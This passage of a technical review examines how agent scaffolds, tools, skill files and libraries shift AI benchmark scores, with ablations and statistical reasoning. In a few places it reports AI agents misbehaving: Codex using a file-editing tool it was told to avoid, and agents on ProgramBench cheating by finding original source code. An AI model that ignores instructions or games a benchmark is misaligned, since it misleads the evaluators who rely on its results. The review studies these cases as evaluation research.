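*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful study to find large effects. GAIA's questions for general assistants require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data and ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a "planner-actor-rater" scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and a "planner-then-executor" scaffold that writes a full plan before it uses any tools. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions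 and 86 harder ones, with its reasoning mode off.

The largest gap was 28 points, between Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions in ReAct (56%) and in planner-actor-rater (84%). On the same questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

Opus's 28-point gap may be too large. A fault in Anthropic's interface broke many Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds, and the figure excludes those runs. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may inflate the planning scaffolds' scores if the broken runs were mostly on harder questions.

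Unlike the other two scaffolds, ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and they improved Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, in a statistical model fitted to both levels. Much of Opus's gap could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organizes the work. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are cleaner evidence that organization matters. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% in planner-then-executor, clearly below its score in planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools.

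Starace measures each gap as the highest of three scores minus the lowest. This also inflates small gaps, because random error alone makes the difference positive. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the expected gap would be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may therefore be mostly due to chance.

HAL's data cover more models and benchmarks, but less evenly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models in these data, mainly comparing HAL's general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. Most of the specialized scaffolds raised accuracy, and in the best cases they matched the general scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialized scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialized scaffold helped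 some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the cost of each run. But these 18 models differ far less than the models in a trend that starts with GPT-2, so the result does not show that scaffolds drove more of the field's progress. Controlling for cost also removes part of a stronger model's advantage if stronger models cost more to run. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from its benchmark's.

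Hardy and colleagues used HAL and a second collection of benchmarks to ask how reliable agent rankings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks does not solve this. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

V / (V + W/n)

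where V is the variance between models, W is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, a test with one scaffold can reach at most 0.5, and a test with four can reach 0.8. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10. The estimates of W are rough, since most of HAL's benchmarks have only two scaffolds.

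### Where it made little difference

METR's February 2026 test compared time horizons instead of scores. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared them with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To allow for chance, it used a bootstrap, resampling the results many times and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favors neither scaffold. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not significantly, since the usual standard requires a figure below 2.5%.

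These percentages show which scaffold the data favor, but not how large a difference could have gone undetected. METR's researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better in that scaffold than GPT-5 did, though probably not by more than a factor of two. Even a factor of two would equal seven months of progress at the rate METR measured in March 2025. The comparison was demanding, though, because METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its own two scaffolds had worked better with the model in preliminary runs. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

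*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models perform better in their developer's own scaffold than in a neutral one. The tasks came from four private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, which limits the risk of memorized answers. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 48.8% of attempts in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The developer's scaffold differed from deepagents by −1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and +1.25 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9).

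Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold on the 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. With this mix of tasks, the two differences nearly cancel out in the average. Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. GPT-5.5 solved every contest task in both scaffolds and showed no such pattern.

The averages also depend on how the tasks were chosen. Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks in the two developers' scaffolds, then kept all 24 that only one scaffold passed, 28 that both passed and 28 that both failed. Tasks that only one scaffold passed are therefore about three times as common in the final pool as in the full suite. The neutral scaffold was also slower with Opus. It hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, compared with one for Anthropic's scaffold, so a longer limit might have raised its score.

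*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest difference, 8 points, has an interval from 0 to 18 points. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

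Part of that factor of 40 may arise because Goose's token count leaves out text that the others include. Its reported total for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per step, which seems too few for a scaffold that sends the growing conversation back to the model each time. OpenCode also had no step limit, although most of its runs stayed below the 40 steps allowed to the other two.

Large cost differences also appear with newer models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 at $4.66 per task in one scaffold, and 52.4% at $19.94 per task in another. A benchmark that reports only scores would miss this more than fourfold difference in cost.

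### No significant difference is not equivalence

Arjmandi's interval for GPT-5.5 includes both zero and a 6-point advantage for OpenAI's scaffold, so the study found no significant difference but did not show that the scaffolds perform equally well. A small or noisy study can fail to find a significant difference even when the true difference is large.

To show equivalence, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 points, and check whether the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5, which would rule out a larger difference in either direction. They use 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. Arjmandi's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 would still reach about +6, so it doesn't show equivalence within 5 points.

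*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, reports that ReAct's overall effect was statistically significant but within 2 points of zero. The data were precise enough to detect this effect, but it is too small to affect most decisions.

*What Does a Harness Buy?*, a study from Shandong University, applies the equivalence test to coding agents. It compares Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, using seven models on the 45 hardest tasks and four of those models on 447 others. The larger set gives 12 comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, and in eight the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. These results are much stronger evidence of a small effect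 than a non-significant result from 50 or 80 tasks. The researchers changed the margin from 10 points to 5 after running the larger set, but this made the test harder to pass.

They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as switching the scaffold. Switching the model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. The second run alone would have suggested a scaffold effect, because mini-SWE-agent was a statistically significant 3.4 points behind OpenCode. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

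A rule of thumb in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) helps to estimate how many tasks a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each of two independent groups needs about 16 × variance / difference² measurements. When both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, there is a single set of differences and the 16 becomes 8. Each task's difference is +1, −1 or 0, so the variance is roughly the share of tasks on which the scaffolds disagree. The Shandong team found disagreement on about 14% of tasks. Detecting 5 points therefore takes

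8 × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 450 tasks

The team's exact calculation gives nearly the same answer, with 447 tasks being enough to detect a 5.2-point difference. A study with 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

### Why the studies disagree

Small samples explain some of the null results, but they don't explain why the Shandong intervals conflict with the 36-point jump on CORE-Bench. A better explanation is that the scaffolds in the Shandong study were all mature products that worked properly with the benchmark, whereas several of the large gaps involve a scaffold with a specific handicap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an extreme case from Zheng and colleagues, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. On a leaderboard, that 54-point gap could look like a difference between scaffolds, even though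 both scores came from the same one.

The largest deficit in the Shandong study fits this explanation. On the 447 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model often reached the output limit before finishing a response. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 runs ended at the limit, nearly all of them failures. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. For a user, this is a real effect of the scaffold, but changing one setting might remove much of it.

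Budgets can create or hide differences in the same way. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests a scaffold feature that shortens old tool results as the model's input fills up. According to Arjmandi's summary, the feature roughly doubled the share of target tests passed when the input limit was tight, but had almost no effect when the limit was generous. However, a larger budget would probably not have let ReAct catch up with planner-then-executor on GAIA, because ReAct already made about three times as many tool calls on the harder questions.

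On HAL, scaffolds built for a specific benchmark usually beat the general one, but they do not always produce the highest score. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the general scaffold, 42% in the specialized one, and 78% in Claude Code, which Anthropic did not build for CORE-Bench.

More elaborate scaffolds can also lower a model's score. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests four models on 58 chains of programming requests, using the plain mini-SWE-agent and three other scaffolds. None of the three raised any model's score. Seven of the 12 differences were compatible with zero and five were clearly negative, the largest being −29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. A company that reports its best score across several scaffolds would have gained nothing here by adding these three to the plain one. A company that tested only in Codex would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3-Flash.

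The type of task also matters, but not in a simple way. The largest gaps between scaffolds come from web research and reproducing papers, and the tightest upper limits on the gap come from software repair. Yet the Shandong team also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and ruled out differences of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds.

### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

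If stronger models need less help from the scaffold, it should confound newer points on a trend line less than older ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Model* by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on three benchmarks, each in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. Among DeepSeek's models, however, OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and gave the strongest only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs some skill to use an elaborate scaffold, and that a very strong model can solve most of the same tasks without one. Leaderboard scores for successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified also show shrinking gains.

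The 3.3-point fall in the Qwen result is well within chance. If two scaffolds disagree on 14% of tasks, as in the Shandong study, a difference measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the change between two such differences has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The gap between scaffolds did, however, narrow gradually across the five models. The Shandong results also suggest a narrowing gap in software repair, since the strongest model on the larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5, varied by only about 2 points between scaffolds.

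On more open-ended work, however, Hu and colleagues found that the strongest models gained the most from OpenCode, while weaker models gained little or nothing. This held on both ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, and GitTaskBench, in which it must use existing projects to complete practical tasks. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Developers may have trained recent models heavily on software repair, which would leave a scaffold less to add there than on newer kinds of work.

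Starace's GAIA results also differ by difficulty. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected the prediction. The evidence against it comes mainly from Claude models, and ReAct again had different tools, so it does not show that scaffold effects generally grow with capability. It is consistent with Hu's finding that these effects need not shrink on work that is still hard for the models.

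Whether a scaffold's benefit grows or shrinks as models improve also depends on the unit of measurement. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) covers five scaffolds and small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and its data show a growing or a shrinking benefit depending on how it is calculated. Percentage points and time horizons can also give opposite results. Suppose a better scaffold raises an older model's success rate on one-hour tasks from 20% to 30%, and a newer model's from 85% to 93%. The benefit is 10 points for the older model and 8 for the newer one. With the formula used earlier, h = t × p / (1 − p), the older model's horizon rises from 15 to 26 minutes, a factor of 1.7, and the newer model's rises from 5.7 to 13.3 hours, a factor of 2.3. Moving both models to the better scaffold would therefore make the horizon trend steeper.

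## Removing tools and written procedures one at a time

Swapping one scaffold for another can show that the scaffold affects results, but not which part of it is responsible. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran two Claude models in two scaffolds on eight small tasks. One scaffold prescribed a workflow, offered four tools, shortened long outputs and stopped every command after 20 seconds. The other had a single shell tool and let the model choose the time limit. The models passed all 32 runs in the plain scaffold and 29 of 32 in the prescriptive one. All three failures came from a software build that takes 35 seconds, which Alfred and Bob had included to test the time limit, so the difference was probably due to that limit rather than the workflow or the extra tools.

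An ablation avoids this kind of mistake by changing one component at a time.

### How to run an ablation

A good starting point is a scaffold that offers only a shell, such as mini-SWE-agent. The researcher runs a model on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed token budget, adds one component, and runs the same tasks again. Each condition needs several runs because scores vary even between runs of the same set-up.

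Components are hard to isolate because they usually come with their own instructions and settings. In the experiments for *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), switching on the tools for background jobs also added a usage guide to the prompt and a ten-minute limit to every shell command. The shell-only condition in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has its own system prompt, with a section explaining that the agent must do everything through the shell. An agent needs to know which tools it has, but the result then measures the combined effect of the tool and its instructions. In the first study, an extra run with the time limit but without the background-job tools would separate the effect of the limit from that of the tools.

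The researcher should also check that the agent can no longer use a removed tool. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), researchers told Codex not to use its file-editing tool but did not disable it. According to the logs, Codex used the tool 7 times in the shell-only condition and 4 times in a condition limited to running code, compared with 344 times in the normal condition.

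Components can also interact. In the PDF example, the August version added a PDF library and a line editor, and the horizon rose from 60 to 120 minutes. Suppose separate runs give 100 minutes with only the library and 90 with only the editor. If their effects were independent, the horizon with both would be 150 minutes (60 × 100/60 × 90/60). It is only 120 because both save tokens from the same budget, so each saves less when the other is present. As a result, adding the library to the January set-up multiplies the horizon by 1.67, but removing it from the August set-up divides the horizon by only 1.33.

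Testing every combination of k components takes 2^k set-ups, or 32 for five components. A smaller plan tests the plain scaffold, the full one, the plain scaffold with each component added, and the full scaffold with each component removed. That takes 2k + 2 set-ups, or 12 for five components. If a component improves performance much more or much less on its own than it does in the full scaffold, it interacts with the others.

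### The NanoHarness experiment

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of component that researchers can switch on separately. They tested six additions, because one of the five, subagents, came in two kinds. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted to re-create all 200 programs in ProgramBench, with at most 300 steps per run and no internet connection. The table shows how many points the score changed when each component was added to the plain scaffold.

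| Component | What it adds | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Context compression | Short previews in place of long outputs; shortened or summarized old messages | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Planning | A to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders to update it | Small gain | Small gain |
| Task-specific subagents | Separate model calls to study the original program, compare outputs and review the submission | +5.91 | +4.46 |
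| General subagents | Separate model calls for requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair | Loss | Loss |
| Skill files | Six procedures, such as how to diagnose a failed build, loaded when needed | Small gain | Larger gain than Qwen's |
| All of these | | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The full version scored 50.25 with Qwen and 51.35 with DeepSeek, within 1.5 points of OpenCode. It used 16% more input tokens than the plain scaffold with Qwen and 7% more with DeepSeek, so a bigger token budget probably does not explain the gain. DeepSeek with general subagents used 52% more input tokens, and its score fell.

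The separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents add up to 10.48 points for Qwen and 8.00 for DeepSeek, more than the full version gained. These two components may overlap, or the harmful components may have lowered the full version's score. Hu and colleagues tested 8 of the 64 possible combinations for each model and did not remove components from the full version, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

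Compression seems to have worked differently when combined with the other components. By itself, it shortened Qwen's average run from 104 steps to 62, but runs in the full version averaged 134. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression deleted details the agent needed later. Qwen's input in the plain scaffold averaged about 38,000 tokens per step, far below the 350,000-token compression budget, so the short previews may have done more damage than the summaries.

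Transcripts show how the full version changed the agents' work. On a task to recreate jq, a program for processing JSON, the agent in the plain scaffold tried out the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In the full version, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent made only 3 trials in the plain scaffold and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 trials and 75% in the full version. Hu and colleagues conclude that good components reduce both aimless exploration and premature confidence, though they chose these two cases as illustrations.

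### Three levels of scaffold control

Some components also make decisions for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates and summary rows. The agent has to submit a clean set of records.

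At level 0, the scaffold retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes the unwanted rows and submits the result, while the model only fills in a template. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. At level 2, the model makes all of these decisions and writes out the cleaned records itself. Eight models averaged between 0 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) at this level, where 1 means exactly the right records.

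The level 1 results help explain the zeros. At this level, the scaffold handles the pages and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry a failed request or skip it. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at level 1, so its zero at level 2 came largely from failing to write out and submit the data. But level 1 could not be used to compare how well the models decide, because they never chose to skip in 120 runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues recommend first running simple scripts, such as one that always retries and one that always skips, to check that the choice affects the score.

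The second half of the "double" confound was the benchmark's scoring program, which checked only a submission's format and the agent's own report. It gave invented records the same score, 0.987, as correct ones. On a task with duplicate records, seven models tied at level 0 whether the researchers used this program or compared the records with the true ones. At level 2, four of the models submitted perfect data, but the program scored their submissions between 0.768 and 0.948. Fixing only the scaffold or only the scoring would therefore have given a misleading comparison.

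If evaluators moved from level 2 to level 0 between two generations of models, the weaker models would appear to improve most. On the duplicates task, Llama's score would rise from 0 to 1 even though its weights were unchanged, while Claude Fable 5 would score 1 both times. Level 2 also distorts scores, because it tests whether a model can write out a long list. The researchers excluded one task that required 750 records, more than a model could submit at once.

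### Skill files

Skill files became common only recently, so they could confound any trend that runs through 2026. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about two million public listings of skill files, almost none from before October 2025. To measure how much good files help, they used files supplied by people with relevant experience for 87 tasks. The files had to describe a general procedure without giving away a task's answer. Eighteen pairs of model and scaffold attempted each task three times with the files and three times without.

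The skill files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pair improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know more of the standard procedures for programming. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. Without a skill file, they improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the standard method and the functions for it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

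Gains from skill files can easily exceed the difference between two models. In the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.1% without skill files. Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% without them and 54.1% with them. An evaluator who installed the files between testing the two models would report a gain of 12.0 points instead of 3.6.

The 16.6-point average gain is probably higher than most users would see. Li and colleagues chose high-quality files and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Agents in ordinary use also have to find the right file. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested how agents perform with a collection of 34,000 files. Performance dropped when irrelevant files appeared beside the useful ones, and fell almost to the level without skill files when the agent had to search a collection that lacked the files written for the task. More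 text did not bring larger gains on SkillsBench either, where the five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average.

Files that models wrote for themselves lowered the scores. In this condition, one session of the agent wrote skill files for a task and a fresh session tried to solve it with them:

| Scaffold and model | No files | Self-written files | Human-supplied files |
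|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues read transcripts with especially large differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the files. That could explain why a score did not rise, but not why one fell by 11 points. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the files sometimes left too little of the run for the task. Some files also contained errors stated as fact. An instruction in one file to convert measurements from millimeters made the final answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept that interpretation too. The clearest success occurred because the first session had leaked a list of the page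 elements that the tests would check.

This condition is a poor test of accumulated know-how. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the model writes the files after seeing the task and uses them at once, so nothing carries over from earlier work. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes a system that optimizes skill files automatically. Its results on SkillsBench were 60.7% with the optimized files, 56.4% with human-supplied ones, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with self-written ones. Models can therefore produce useful procedures, but apparently not in a single attempt without feedback.

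### Libraries that agents build for themselves

An agent can also build up know-how by saving functions it wrote for one task to use in the next. Designers of early systems that did this reported higher scores and attributed them to reuse. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked two of these systems and found almost no reuse.

The first system, LEGO-Prover, writes computer-checked proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved statements that later proofs can build on. It had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, of which about 1,200 appeared in the prompts for successful final attempts and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped the system from sharing anything between problems, it solved only one fewer of the 12 problems they tested.

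The second, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. It makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with functions from its library, and picks the most common answer. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused a stored function three times. The researchers then removed the library but kept the 15 attempts. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. If they had also dropped the five library attempts, they could not have separated the effect of removing the library from the effect of making fewer attempts.

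These models were weak by current standards, and standard Python libraries already cover much of what the questions have in common. Agents now retrieve stored material far more often. In *LAGO* (2026), 79% to 86% of the components that carried out subtasks came from the system's library. *LAGO* warns that this rate counts retrievals and does not show that the retrieved content helped. A researcher could test whether it helped by replacing it with irrelevant text of the same length and seeing whether the score falls.

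Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, tested stronger models on a related question. One agent wrote a complete library, such as one for reading command-line options, and three other agents used it to write programs. The benchmark has 15 libraries and 242 programming problems. Programs that used libraries by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86.6% of tests, compared with 85.4% for those that used established human-written libraries and 86.4% for those that used no library.

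The libraries made the programs simpler. On a scale where 100 matches an expert's solution, simplicity averaged 46.3 without a library, 61.5 with human-written libraries and 64.5 with ones written by Opus 5.5. But each problem cost about 17 cents with Opus 5.5's libraries and 10 cents without any. The agents also rewrote much of what they were given. Orlanski and colleagues labeled about 13,600 lines of this rebuilt code by hand and found that 41% repeated functions that were in the library but hidden or broken.

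A time horizon is based on whether agents pass tasks, so it would not capture this gain in simplicity. The benchmark may also understate how much libraries help agents succeed, because it was designed so that agents could solve every problem without one.

### Surprise and rebuilding

When a score falls after a researcher removes a tool, the model may have needed the tool, or it may only have been trained to work with it. The second effect can be large. When Lee and colleagues tested imitation training on one format for tool requests, the model's success rate in another format fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. The model seems to have lost mostly the ability to use the interface, since on another benchmark, adding rehearsals that only involved copying out a given answer raised the score from 19.8% to 37.0%.

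Training can remove much of a model's difficulty with an unfamiliar scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a training system called Polar, which raised a model's score by only 0.6 points in the model's own scaffold, Qwen Code, but by 22.6 points in Codex. A test in Codex before that training would have made the model look much less able than it was.

Requests in a transcript for tools that no longer exist show that the model has not adjusted to their removal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that trained on runs from a specialized scaffold and then used up their turns requesting its tools in a plainer one. The training left their score on a chemistry task unchanged at 12%. Researchers can count such requests in each run, and can also let the model practice in the reduced scaffold before measuring how much the tool contributed.

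A model with a shell can also rebuild the missing tool, which makes the tool seem less important than it is. The Codex logs show almost no use of the editing tool after researchers told the agent to avoid it, but they do not include a count of edits made through shell commands. A small drop in score after removing an editor therefore shows only that the model can manage without that tool, since it may still be editing files through the shell.

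An agent that rebuilds a missing tool leaves behind long shell commands, small helper scripts and repeated errors with quotation marks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares pairs of Codex runs with the same model and random seed. In one pair, the agent had to save a note containing an apostrophe. With only a shell, it spent ten steps recovering from the errors the apostrophe caused. With a file-writing tool, it saved the note in one call. Both runs passed. In another pair, similar errors kept the shell-only agent from reading the structure of a database, and it failed because it entered null values where the task required empty text. With a database tool, the agent looked at the existing rows and succeeded.

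Both effects can change from one model generation to the next. A newer model with more training on particular tools may be disrupted more when they are removed, but it may also be better at rebuilding them. A tool's measured value can therefore rise or fall even if it saves as much work as before. Reporting steps and tokens alongside the score helps, because rebuilding a tool usually takes extra steps even when the run passes.

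## Withholding libraries, existing code and the internet

An agent that loses its editing tool can edit files with a few shell commands instead, but replacing a library may take thousands of lines of code. A library can therefore shorten a task far more than most tools do, and a scoring program that checks only the finished work won't show how much work the library saved.

### Assembling and writing

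Suppose the task is to write a small command-line program in Rust that reads the options a user types, rejects invalid ones and prints a help message. A Rust library called clap does all of this. One agent adds clap and describes the options in 20 lines, while another writes several hundred lines to do the same job. If both programs work, both agents get credit for a task of the same length.

The library also helps an agent that could not have written the longer version. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it never recovers from. It finishes a 300-step task with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a library cuts the task to 60 steps, the probability rises to 0.99^60, or about 55%. To do as well without the library, the agent would have to make such mistakes only a fifth as often per step.

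Agents can rebuild some libraries. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* describes zerodep, a collection of popular Python libraries that its developers rewrote with AI help, using only Python's standard library. They checked each rewrite against the original, so they still benefited from existing code even though the rewrites do not use it.

### Four forms of access

Agents can get existing code in four ways:

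| Form of access | Example | How to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages installed in advance | A PDF library is already on the test machine | Remove it |
| Packages the agent may download | The agent fetches the library from a registry, a public store of packages | Block the registry |
| Code found online | The agent copies a similar program from GitHub | Block the web |
| Code remembered from training | The model writes out a library function it saw in its training data | Impossible; private or very recent programs reduce the benefit |

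The forms overlap because a downloaded package often includes its source code. An agent allowed to install and use a package can usually also read how it works, or find the whole solution inside it.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, withheld downloads and the web from agents that had to rebuild 200 existing programs, from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. Each task works as follows:

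1. An agent compiles the original program from its public source code and writes tests of its visible behavior. For the compression tool Zstandard, one test changes a byte in a compressed file and checks that the program detects the damage. The median task has 770 tests.
2. The researchers copy the compiled program and its documentation to a clean machine, along with test files such as images that a model might be unable to make. The agent can run the program but cannot read or decompile it.
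3. The agent under test tries out the program, then writes its own version in any language, with a script to build it. It has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, no internet connection and no access to the tests.
4. The researchers delete any copies of the original program, build the agent's version and run the tests. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

The machines come with tools for Rust, Go, Python, C and C++, but no packages chosen for the task. The original programs rely on a median of 10 libraries, and one uses 113. The agents did not rebuild all of that code. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

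None of the nine models in the paper, published on May 6, 2026, solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced the first solution, by GPT-5.5, which wrote the program in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another. On May 11, the benchmark's home page, *ProgramBench* (2026), listed GPT-5.5 with one of 200 tasks solved, and with at least 95% of the tests passed on 13.5% of tasks at its highest reasoning setting. At its default setting, GPT-5.5 reached that 95% threshold on only 1.5% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 reached it on none at its own default, so most of the apparent jump between the two models came from more reasoning.

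A later score for Claude Fable 5 would need a similar check. Its safeguards sent some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

Missing packages do not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Yang and colleagues also ran four models with internet access, while still forbidding them to look up the original source code. Apart from the runs that involved cheating, the home page reports no dramatic improvement. But the models solved almost no tasks in either condition, so a modest benefit from packages would hardly show up in the main score.

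In those runs, a majority of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and about 20% of those attempted by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for finding source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. While rebuilding a file-opening utility called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source of clap and other libraries in a local package folder. Five judges called this cheating, and four considered it legitimate because the agent had not read handlr's own code. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was simpler than trying to define cheating. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that blocking it did not end every shortcut.

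Blocking the network also limits which programs a benchmark can include. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a chess client that connects to an online service and a program that displays Wikipedia articles. They kept 18 networking tools, which agents can test against a server on their own machine.

Some tasks may be nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to libraries. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests for seqtk, a program for biological sequence data, cover two commands missing from the documentation. Yang and colleagues had reported that their audit of all 200 tasks found no such tests. If the critique is right, even a perfect programmer might fail some tasks, because nothing would prompt them to try the undocumented commands.

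### MirrorCode: the same restrictions, more feedback

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop and fund, also requires agents to rebuild programs without the source code, the internet or third-party libraries. METR (2026) published preliminary results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June. Its 25 target programs include command-line utilities, cryptography tools and language interpreters.

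MirrorCode's agents get more help than ProgramBench's. Besides the original program and its documentation, they have example test inputs and a tool that runs their code on the visible tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot pass by storing the right answers in a table. For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

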